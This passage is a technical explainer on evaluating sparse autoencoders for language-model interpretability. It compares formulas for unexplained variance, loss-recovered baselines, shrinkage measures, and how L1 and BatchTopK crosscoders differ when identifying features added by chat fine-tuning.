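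Dense features also complicate averages. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and an L0 of 50, and 50 of its features each fire on 30% of inputs. Those 50 dense features make up 0.3% of a random sample of features, but 15 of the 50 features active on a typical input. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the usual interpretability score, an average over randomly chosen features, hardly penalises an SAE for having frequent features that nobody can interpret. They explored weighting each feature by how often it fires, but this would give the ultra-rare cluster in the 2023 replication almost no influence, so a low-quality majority could go unnoticed.

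### Effects on later results

Dead features can change the results of tests that don't measure them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, measures feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for the word "short" may fire instead of the feature for "starts with S", leaving an unexplained gap in the words that the general feature fires on. In the first release, ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had less absorption than other designs, which looked like an advantage.

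For the next release, the team retrained the ReLU SAEs with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe instead of the 2023 one, and the retrained SAEs had the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues investigated and concluded that the earlier SAEs had probably scored well because so many of their features were dead. This is plausible, because a dead feature for "short" can't absorb anything. But the new recipe also changed the penalty and the treatment of decoder norms, and the team doesn't report an experiment that varied only the number of dead features.

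Automated interpretation has a similar weakness. One language model writes an explanation of each feature, and another checks how well the explanation predicts when the feature fires. According to one of its developers, EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline silently excluded dead features, and a proposed change would log the exclusions more clearly. Suppose two SAEs have 10,000 features each, with 5% dead in one and 60% in the other, and the living features score 0.80 on average in both. The pipeline would report 0.80 for both, while counting dead features as zero would give 0.76 and 0.32. Both ways of averaging are valid, but readers need to know how many features were excluded to understand what the score covers.

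Some studies report what they left out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model that predicts molecular structures, states that it sampled 150 features from the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing frequency and that 141 passed its activity screen. By one statistical test, 61 of them were interpretable. Readers can calculate that this is 43% of the features tested and 41% of those sampled, and can see that the result doesn't cover the most frequent features.

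*MetaSAEs* trains SAEs to have features that overlap less, and measures success by how often pairs of features fire together, where lower is better. Dead features score close to zero, so a method that simply killed features would appear to succeed. The paper checks for this and reports that its best SAE for GPT-2 Large has no dead features, compared with two in the baseline, and no large group of nearly dead ones.

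## Reconstruction scores and their denominators

Unlike L0 and the dead-feature count, which are counts, a reconstruction score is a ratio that compares the SAE's error with the error of a cruder substitute for the activations, such as their mean or a vector of zeros. Researchers use different substitutes and ways of averaging, often under the same name, so the same SAE can explain 89% or 50% of the variance in the same data, depending on these choices.

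### Three formulas for FVU

Let $e_n=\|\mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\|_2^2$ be the squared error on token $n$, and let $v_n=\|\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2$ be that token's squared distance from the mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. With $N$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, the three versions of FVU are

$$\text{pooled: }\ \frac{\sum_n e_n}{\sum_n v_n}\qquad\quad \text{per-token: }\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{e_n}{v_n}\qquad\quad \text{per-dimension: }\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_j\frac{\sum_n (x_{nj}-\hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj}-\mu_j)^2}$$

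Explained variance is one minus FVU in each case. The training loop in the first section computes the pooled version, and the code for the others looks very similar:

```python
sq_err = (x - x_hat) ** 2                  # one row per token
sq_dev = (x - x.mean(dim=0)) ** 2

pooled        = sq_err.sum() / sq_dev.sum()
per_token     = (sq_err.sum(dim=1) / sq_dev.sum(dim=1)).mean()
per_dimension = (sq_err.sum(dim=0) / sq_dev.sum(dim=0)).mean()
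```

For example, one token in a large dataset might have a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. Pooled FVU for these two tokens is 10.9/101, or about 0.11. Per-token FVU is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.50. The distant token almost completely determines the pooled result, while the per-token version gives both tokens equal weight.

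If the same numbers described two dimensions instead of two tokens, pooled FVU would again be 0.11 and per-dimension FVU would be 0.50. Per-dimension FVU also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations and reconstructions together generally changes it, but doesn't change the other two versions because every distance stays the same.

By default, scikit-learn's `explained_variance_score` averages the scores of individual dimensions. If a dimension never varies, its denominator is zero, and the function gives it a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any others. A dimension fixed at 1,000 that the SAE reconstructs as 999.9 on some tokens and 1,000.1 on others would score 0. This is a practical concern because some models have dimensions with large, nearly constant values.

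Libraries can also compute the numerator differently. Someone filed an issue with Apache Spark, a data-processing system, objecting that its explained-variance function used the variance of the errors instead of the usual sum of their squares. The two approaches agree only if the predictions have no systematic offset. If an SAE reproduces every activation perfectly except for a constant offset of length 1, on data with a total variance of 1, the variance of its errors is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. It therefore explains 100% of the variance by the first formula and 0% by the second.

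### The clustering comparison

Shortly after the first release of SAEBench, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex) asked whether a high explained variance shows that activations are sums of sparse features. He compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. This amounts to an SAE with an L0 of 1. With as many clusters as the SAEs had features, clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance on two layers of Pythia-70M, which the SAEs matched only with an L0 above 100.

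Another researcher, Josh Engels, tried to reproduce the result and got 60%, or 72% when he used Heimersheim's FVU code. Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean, but correcting this hardly changed the numbers. The larger problem was that he had computed pooled FVU for the clusters but copied the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, where SAEBench's code had computed the ratio for each token and then averaged. He later called the results of that comparison nonsense. With one formula for both methods, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as the oldest SAE design but less than better SAEs, which often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim withdrew the original claim and concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

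Even the corrected figures show how easy it is to beat the mean. In a rough test on GPT-2, which Engels told readers to treat with caution, clustering with 3,072 centres explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with $k=32$ explained about 95%. If clustering replaced the mean as the baseline, the SAE's score would drop from 95% to 62%, because the SAE removes 8 of the 13 percentage points of error that clustering leaves.

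### Definition or bug

In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that per-token FVU had to be a bug, because it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. A single token with a small denominator can indeed distort the average. If 999 tokens each have a ratio of 0.1, and one token has an error of 0.5 and a squared distance of 0.01 from the mean, its ratio of 50 raises the average from 0.10 to 0.15.

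Readers of the SAELens code disagreed about which formula it used. One commenter pointed to a line that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, as pooled FVU requires. Heimersheim replied that this sum ran over the dimensions of each vector, and that the code averaged over tokens after dividing.

Heimersheim considered pooled FVU more sensible than per-token FVU, but thought people treated the two as alternative definitions. He argued that using per-token FVU makes little difference as long as a comparison uses it throughout. Across a set of SAEs, he found that the two versions were roughly proportional, although the ratio between them differed between layer 3 and layer 4.

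A short calculation shows how this could happen. If the size of the error is unrelated to a token's distance from the mean, then

$$\frac{\text{per-token FVU}}{\text{pooled FVU}} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n v_n\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{1}{v_n}\Big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the data, so the factor is the same for every SAE on a given layer. If half the tokens have a squared distance from the mean of 2 and half have 1, the factor is 1.125. If the squared distances are 100 and 1, it is 25.5. A chart of per-token FVU by layer therefore reflects both reconstruction quality and how unevenly the tokens are spread around the mean.

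Consistency is not always enough within a layer either, because two SAEs can distribute their errors differently. Here are the two tokens from before, with another SAE added:

| SAE | Error on distant token | Error on near token | Pooled FVU | Per-token FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Q | 20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

P is better by the pooled formula, and Q is better by the per-token formula. TopK and BatchTopK might differ in this way, since BatchTopK can give more features to some tokens than to others. Such reversals were probably uncommon among the SAEs Heimersheim tested, because the factor he found was nearly constant.

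He contacted the SAEBench team about changing the formula or offering both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens. Which formula applies today is unclear from the libraries' published descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues define explained variance only in words, as how much of the data's variability the model captures, which fits all three formulas. The introduction to version 6 of SAELens gives no formula. Anyone comparing scores from these libraries therefore needs to check the evaluation code in the release that produced them. Switching from the per-token to the pooled formula would raise P's explained variance from 50% to 89% with its weights unchanged.

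### Raw length in place of variance

Some code divides the squared error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance. The two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2$$

Suppose the activations have a mean of length 5 and a total variance of 1, so their average squared length is 26. An SAE that outputs the mean on every input has an average squared error of 1. It scores $1-1/26$, or 96%, if the error is divided by the average squared length, and 0% if it is divided by the variance. In terms of the ratio $\gamma$ from the previous section, the first score is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 99.6% when $\gamma$ is 15.

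Centring the data removes the mean from the raw-length denominator. An SAE with a squared error of 0.2 would score 99.2% by raw length before centring and 80% afterwards, although it reconstructs the activations equally well. A researcher who added centring to prevent dead features might conclude that it had made the reconstruction worse. The variance-based score is 80% in both cases.

Failing to subtract the mean matters little when the mean is small compared with the spread. It hardly affected Heimersheim's clustering results on Pythia-70M, and the scores for an early set of GPT-2 Small SAEs were very similar after their developer added the missing subtraction. Anyone who concluded from these cases that centring is optional could be badly misled on a model with a large mean.

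Even without an explicit denominator, mean squared error depends on a divisor. For GPT-2 Small, averaging the squared error over both tokens and dimensions gives a number 768 times smaller than summing over dimensions and averaging only over tokens, so an error of 76.8 per token appears as 0.1. Since the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ balances this error against sparsity, changing the divisor in the loss also changes the effective strength of the penalty.

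Pooled FVU also depends on which tokens the evaluation includes. The token that marks the beginning of a text typically has an unusually long activation vector. In a hypothetical 128-token text, this token has a squared distance of 10,000 from a fixed mean and an error of 10, while the other 127 each have a squared distance of 1 and an error of 0.5. The SAE explains 99.3% of the pooled variance with the first token included and 50% without it. Per-token explained variance is about 50% either way, which is an advantage of that formula. Excluding such tokens from pooled FVU, and disclosing the exclusion, avoids the outlier without introducing near-zero denominators.

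### Loss recovered and its baseline

FVU treats every direction in activation space alike, although some matter much more to the model's predictions than others. Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions instead. With $L$ for the model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ for its loss with the SAE inserted and $L_{\text{abl}}$ for its loss under a destructive baseline, the general formula is

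$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{abl}}-L}$$

The usual baseline is zero ablation, which replaces each activation vector with zeros. SAEBench uses it, and so does the code for AI Safety Foundation's *reconstruction score*, a metric in another SAE library.

In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda report that an SAE on GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zero ablation raised it above 10. Taking 10 as the baseline gives a reconstruction score of 6.94/7.12, or 97.5%. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 5, the score would be 1.94/2.12, or 91.5%. In both cases the SAE raises the loss by 0.18, so the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 16%. Conmy and Nanda didn't consider this a particularly high-quality SAE, since most of its 131,072 features were dead.

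Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that zero ablation is too poor a baseline and that mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation, is easier to justify. An SAE with no active features still outputs its decoder bias, which can equal the average activation. If mean ablation gave a loss of 5 in the GPT-2 XL example, such an SAE would recover 5/7.12, or 70%, of the loss relative to zero ablation but none relative to mean ablation.

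They also point out that the score is hard to compare between parts of a model. Ablating the output of one MLP layer usually does much less damage than ablating the residual stream, so the denominator is smaller. If the SAE raises the loss by 0.05 in both places, and ablation raises it by 0.2 at the MLP and by 7 in the residual stream, the scores are 75% and 99.3%. They therefore suggest reporting the raw increase in loss, as they did in their later JumpReLU paper.

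When the model, layer and evaluation text are fixed, changing the baseline only stretches and shifts the scale, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in defence of their own plots, which used zero ablation. The ranking of SAEs therefore stays the same. The baseline matters when someone calls a score of 97.5% high, averages scores across layers, or compares them with results from another codebase.

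SAEBench's description gives the range of this score as 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't enforce either limit. The score is negative if the reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than the ablation does, and above 1 if the reconstruction improves them. Clipping the score to this range would hide both cases.

Loss recovered can also be 100% when the model's predictions have changed. For example, a model might have to choose between two possible next tokens, and give the correct one a probability of 0.8 in one text and 0.2 in another. If inserting the SAE swaps these probabilities, the average loss stays the same, so loss recovered is 100%. KL divergence, which compares the two sets of predictions directly, would be 0.83, whereas identical predictions would give zero. SAEBench reports both measures.

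### The same SAE with different losses

Two researchers obtained very different losses for the early GPT-2 Small SAEs mentioned above. The developer's figures looked good, but the other researcher found that an SAE near the start of the model explained 95% of the variance and still raised the loss from about 3.3 to 6.45. They checked for mismatched activations, padding, and errors in handling the decoder bias before a third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. The developer had trained and evaluated the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, while the other researcher evaluated them on longer ones. The results agreed when the length was restricted to 128 tokens.

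Both evaluations were correct for the text they used. The same effect didn't appear in the second researcher's SAEs for Pythia, possibly because the two models encode a token's position differently. A change in context length is easy to miss in an evaluation script, and in this case explained variance reflected little of the damage to the model's predictions.

A loss-based score can also improve because the model has changed. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) keep a trained SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model around it to reduce the increase in loss. If this halved the 0.18 increase in the GPT-2 XL example, loss recovered would rise from 97.5% to 98.7% with the same SAE weights. This helps someone who wants to run the model with the SAE inserted, but it is not evidence that the SAE describes the original model better.

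Replacing the encoder also changes the score without changing the features' directions. In a note published alongside Conmy and Nanda's, Lewis Smith kept the decoders of trained SAEs and used a slower search procedure to choose the active features and their strengths. The search generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. In a one-layer model, the best decoder came from an SAE trained at an L0 of 99, even when the search was limited to far fewer features. Reconstruction scores measure an encoder and decoder together, so a poor score doesn't show which of them caused it.

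### Shrinkage and the L2 ratio

The shrinkage from an L1 penalty also makes reconstructions too short. This lowers the L2 ratio, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input, but so does an incomplete reconstruction. If the SAE leaves out a component perpendicular to everything it captured, the output is shorter than the input even though nothing has shrunk.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two effects by asking how much longer the reconstructions should be to minimise the squared error. Their relative reconstruction bias, written here as $\beta$, is the reciprocal of that best scaling factor:

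$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

A value of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. For the input $(2,1)$, the measures behave as follows:

| Reconstruction | L2 ratio | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): one component missing, no shrinkage | 0.89 | 1 |
| (1.9, 0): one component missing, the other 5% too small | 0.85 | 0.95 |

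The L2 ratio is below 1 in both rows, while $\beta$ isolates the 5%. The L1-based measure of Chaudhry and colleagues can also count missing components as shrinkage, so their figure of up to about 25% may overstate the shrinkage.

Scaling the input to match the reconstruction, instead of the reverse, gives a different ratio, $\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]/\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$, which is 0.8 in the top row and would wrongly suggest shrinkage. An early version of the Gated SAE paper mixed up these two problems and published an incorrect formula. Sam Marks tested it on a one-dimensional input of 1 with a reconstruction of 0.5, where the bias should be 0.5, and the formula gave about 0.58. The error vanishes as $\beta$ approaches 1, which helps explain why the team hadn't noticed it. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, still had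 a bias near 1 after the correction.

A large mean can hide shrinkage from $\beta$ too. Return to the data with a mean of length 5 and a total variance of 1, and let the decoder bias supply the mean exactly while the features reproduce every deviation from it at 75% of the correct size. Then

$$\beta = \frac{25+0.75^2}{25+0.75} \approx 0.993$$

If we subtract the mean from both the inputs and the reconstructions before computing $\beta$, the same SAE has a $\beta$ of 0.75, which shows the 25% shrinkage.

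Multiplying all reconstructions by $1/\beta$ corrects their average scale but doesn't necessarily repair the SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found evidence that an L1 penalty also causes the SAE to learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

### Targets that differ from the input

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so the denominator of its FVU has to be the variance of the output. The training loop in the first section uses `x` both as the encoder's input and as the target. Someone adapting it for a transcoder might change the target in the error calculation but forget to change it in the denominator. If the inputs have a total variance of 100, the outputs have a variance of 4 and the squared error is 1, the code would report an FVU of 1% when the correct value is 25%. The code would run without an error if the input and output vectors have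 the same number of dimensions, as they often do.

The L2 ratio needs the same correction. A perfect transcoder can have outputs much shorter than its inputs, so comparing the two lengths would make it appear to have severe shrinkage.

### Averaging over layers or models

When a tool reconstructs several layers at once, researchers have to decide how to combine the scores. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that activation lengths differ widely between layers in GPT-2 Small and reports similar patterns in Llama 2 and Gemma. Suppose one layer has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 50%, and another has a variance of 99 and an FVU of 5%. Joining their vectors and computing one pooled FVU gives 5.5%, while averaging the two scores gives 27.5%. The pooled FVU barely reflects the layer that the tool reconstructs badly. Heimersheim recommended calculating the scores separately and averaging them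 only if they are similar.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* follows this approach with a crosscoder that reconstructs the same layer in the Gemma 2 2B base model and in the chat model trained from it. The crosscoder has 16,384 features and an L0 of 81.

| Model | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.90% | 95.43% | 0.488 |
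| Chat | 77.56% | 95.67% | 0.453 |

The two models' scores are so close that averaging them loses almost no information. But a crosscoder that explained 99% of the variance in one model and 56% in the other would also average about 77%, and that gap would be a serious problem for a tool meant to compare the models.

The gap between 77% explained variance and 95% loss recovered depends heavily on the zero-ablation baseline. Dividing the increase in loss by the share not recovered shows that zero ablation raised the loss by about 10.7 in the base model and 10.5 in the chat model. An increase of 0.488 in the base model therefore lowers its loss-recovered score by less than five percentage points, even though it reduces the model's probability for the correct next token by about 39% in a typical case. The base model's score is only two points below that of the GPT-2 XL SAE, but its raw increase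 in loss is 2.7 times as large.

The explained variance comes from one batch of 4,096 shuffled activations, and the losses come from 40 sequences of 1,024 tokens, all drawn from the training distribution. The post describes the crosscoder as viable for interpretability research but with substantial room for improvement, and notes that no other public crosscoders were available for comparison.

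## Crosscoders: decoder norms as evidence of what fine-tuning added

In an ordinary SAE, a feature's decoder norm means little on its own, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the output. A crosscoder gives each feature two decoder vectors, one for each of two models, and this rescaling doesn't change the ratio of their norms. Researchers have used this ratio to look for concepts that a language model acquired in fine-tuning. This extra training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, which answers questions and refuses some requests. Whether the ratio can identify such concepts depends on the sparsity rule.

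### One feature, two decoder vectors

Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. To train one, researchers run the same text through both models and collect a pair of activation vectors for each token, $\mathbf{x}_b$ from the base model and $\mathbf{x}_c$ from the chat model. The encoder reads both vectors and gives each feature a single activation, and a separate decoder for each model turns the activations back into a vector:

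$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i^b\cdot\mathbf{x}_b+\mathbf{e}_i^c\cdot\mathbf{x}_c+b_i\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_b=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^b+\mathbf{b}_b,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^c+\mathbf{b}_c$$

A feature always fires for both models at once, but it can contribute more to one reconstruction than to the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure the imbalance with the relative norm difference:

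$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^c\|_2-\|\mathbf{d}_i^b\|_2}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_i^c\|_2,\|\mathbf{d}_i^b\|_2)}+1\right)$$

When $\Delta$ is 0.5, a feature's two decoder vectors are equally long, and when it is 1, the base vector has length zero. A feature counts as chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. Base-only features have a $\Delta$ of at most 0.1, and shared features have one between 0.4 and 0.6.

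If the base model does not represent a concept at all, a base decoder vector for it can only add error, so training shrinks that vector to zero. Researchers therefore took a base decoder norm of zero as a sign that the concept was new in the chat model. This infers the cause from its effect, so it fails if anything else can shrink the base vector.

The ratio also requires the two models' activations to be on the same scale. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations had larger norms, which shifted the whole distribution of $\Delta$ upwards. If those norms were 25% larger, a concept both models used in the same way would have a $\Delta$ of 0.6, at the edge of the shared range.

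### Complete shrinkage

The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty that adds up the two norms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}_b-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_b\|_2^2+\|\mathbf{x}_c-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_c\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^b\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_i^c\|_2\big)$$

As in an ordinary SAE, a single feature that represents a concept of strength $s$ contributes only $s-\lambda/2$, or nothing if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models, so the weaker contribution loses a larger share and may vanish. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. With $\lambda=1$, every contribution loses 0.5:

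| True strength, chat | True strength, base | Learned, chat | Learned, base | $\Delta$ from true strengths | $\Delta$ from learned norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows look identical in the crosscoder, although the base model represents one of the concepts at a quarter of its strength in the chat model. A smaller $\lambda$ narrows the range of strengths that disappear but doesn't eliminate it. L1 crosscoders also typically show three separate peaks in $\Delta$ (base-only, shared and chat-only), which had looked like natural categories. The penalty helps produce these peaks by moving intermediate values of $\Delta$ towards the ends.

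### Latent decoupling

An L1 crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features. Suppose a concept, always at strength 1, is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10 and only in the base model on another 10. The most informative description uses three features, one for each case. The crosscoder could instead use two, one for every occurrence in the chat model and one for every occurrence in the base model.

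| Description | Features needed | L1 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 180 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 180 | 180 |

Both descriptions give the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, because the penalty counts both of a shared feature's decoder vectors every time it fires. The two-feature version also leaves a feature free for another use. Its chat feature has a base norm of zero and a $\Delta$ of 1, but on 80 of the 90 tokens where it fires, the concept is present in the base model too.

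This is called latent decoupling ("latent" is the paper's word for a feature). Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of it in their L1 crosscoder, where pairs of chat-only and base-only features had decoder vectors that pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.

BatchTopK breaks the tie because it limits the number of activations, and the two-feature version uses 80 more. It also removes the cause of complete shrinkage. BatchTopK ranks features by their activation multiplied by the sum of their two decoder norms, but the loss doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, so it doesn't favor shrinking a base vector that reduces the error.

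### A penalty chosen to favour exclusive features

The pressure towards zero norms was deliberate. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe the sum of norms as a key design choice that encourages features to belong to one model. They report finding no exclusive features with the alternative, which joins the two decoder vectors end to end and penalises the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^b\|^2+\|\mathbf{d}^c\|^2}$.

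The number of exclusive features in an L1 crosscoder depends partly on how its designers combined the base and chat decoder norms in the penalty. For a feature with a chat norm of 2, adding a base vector of length 0.5 raises the summed penalty from 2 to 2.5 but the joint penalty only from 2 to 2.06. In the decoupling example, the joint penalty would be about 133 for the three-feature description and 180 for the two-feature one, which would favor keeping the shared feature.

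Anthropic's team had found these features odd because they fired about ten times as often as shared features, many responded to unrelated contexts, and the two models had nearly equal numbers of them. In a toy model with known answers, the high firing rates appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. The team attributes the high rates to the crosscoder's limited capacity. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive one has to fire more often to reduce the total error enough to be learned.

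The equal numbers were harder to explain. The basic toy model didn't reproduce them, but a version in which concepts were sometimes active in only one model did. The decoupling example involves the same situation and yields one exclusive feature for each model. Decoupling can't account for every exclusive feature, though. The L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones, so fewer than half of the chat-only features could each be paired with a different base-only one.

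### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only features were spurious, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat decoder vector and asks how much of it is present in some other set of vectors $\mathbf{y}_n$, using a least-squares fit over many tokens:

$$\beta_i(\mathbf{y}) = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_n\big\|\beta f_{i,n}\,\mathbf{d}_i^c-\mathbf{y}_n\big\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_n f_{i,n}\;\mathbf{d}_i^c\cdot\mathbf{y}_n}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^c\|_2^2\,\sum_n f_{i,n}^2}$$

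The fit runs four times per feature, on each model's reconstruction error and on each model's reconstruction, and gives two ratios:

$$\nu_i^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta_i(\text{base error})}{\beta_i(\text{chat error})},\qquad \nu_i^{r}=\frac{\beta_i(\text{base reconstruction})}{\beta_i(\text{chat reconstruction})}$$

The chat error here still includes the feature's own contribution, so a feature absent from the base model has an error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ of about 0/1. A high $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's error contains something the feature could have explained. A high $\nu^{r}$ indicates decoupling, because other features already supply the same content to the base reconstruction. The paper calls $\nu^{r}$ the reconstruction ratio, but it doesn't measure the crosscoder's accuracy, as reconstruction scores such as FVU do.

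Latent scaling separates cases that decoder norms fail to distinguish. In the last two rows of the shrinkage table, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is 0.25 for the concept that the base model represents weakly and 0 for the one it lacks. These values equal the ratios of the true strengths. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of the chat feature's 90 tokens, so $\nu^{r}$ is 0.89.

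Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5. The limit for $\nu^{r}$ is looser because decoder vectors overlap, so the base reconstruction contains part of the direction of even a genuine chat feature.

### Gemma 2 2B under two sparsity rules

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100.

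| Label | Range of $\Delta$ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features under L1 failed the latent scaling thresholds, while most of the 134 under BatchTopK passed. The paper plots the L1 features that passed in a histogram but doesn't give their number in the text.

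The 0.9 cutoff included too many features under L1 and too few under BatchTopK. Only 134 BatchTopK features were above it, compared with 3,176 L1 features, so a researcher who kept the cutoff would conclude that switching to BatchTopK had destroyed 96% of the evidence about chat-tuning. Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of features by taking the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$. More of these were chat-specific than of the 3,176 L1 features, whatever limit they set on the two ratios.

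Under BatchTopK, $\Delta$ also agreed well with latent scaling. The paper reports correlation strengths of 0.73 for $\nu^{r}$ and 0.87 for $\nu^{\varepsilon}$. Under L1, however, chat-only features that fired more often tended to have a higher $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ (a rank correlation of 0.83), meaning they were less chat-specific.

The two runs differed in more than the sparsity rule. Decoder vectors started at a norm of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one, which also had an auxiliary loss for dead features. According to the paper, the starting norms were crucial for convergence, so matching them may not have been practical. But $\Delta$ is computed from decoder norms, and the experiment can't rule out that the starting norms affected it.

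### A test on the chat model's behaviour

Both $\Delta$ and latent scaling describe activations, so neither shows whether a feature affects the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^c$ of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations. The more the added features reduce the divergence, the more of the chat model's behaviour they account for.

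Near the start of a response, where the two models differ most, adding every feature reduced the divergence by 78% with either crosscoder, so the two captured the difference equally well. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the higher $\Delta$ reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta$ did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result.

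The test was harder for $\Delta$ in the L1 crosscoder, where all 3,176 features had values between 0.9 and 1, than in the BatchTopK one, where the values covered a wider range. But latent scaling succeeded on the same L1 features, so there was a difference to find. Although the formula for $\Delta$ was identical in both crosscoders, its values under L1 largely reflected the penalty's effect on the base vectors, while under BatchTopK they were a fairly good indicator of which concepts the base model lacked.

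The pattern held on other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 2,442 features chat-only, many of them spuriously, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had few such problems. The result was the same for Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues also examined the open-source Gemma 2 2B crosscoder from the previous section, which another team had trained with an L1 penalty. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% had a $\nu^{r}$ typical of shared features, and complete shrinkage appeared worse than in their own crosscoder.

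### What BatchTopK leaves in place

BatchTopK favours shared features more directly than L1 does. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total loss by 1.2 with one activation, so it is selected over a chat feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, which removes this advantage. The crosscoder then had more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more truly chat-specific features.

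Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) question whether crosscoders should be the default tool in a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap in predictions between the models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and its chat-specific features did not fire unusually often. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also recovered 60%, so even an accurate list of its chat-only features leaves out much of what changed.

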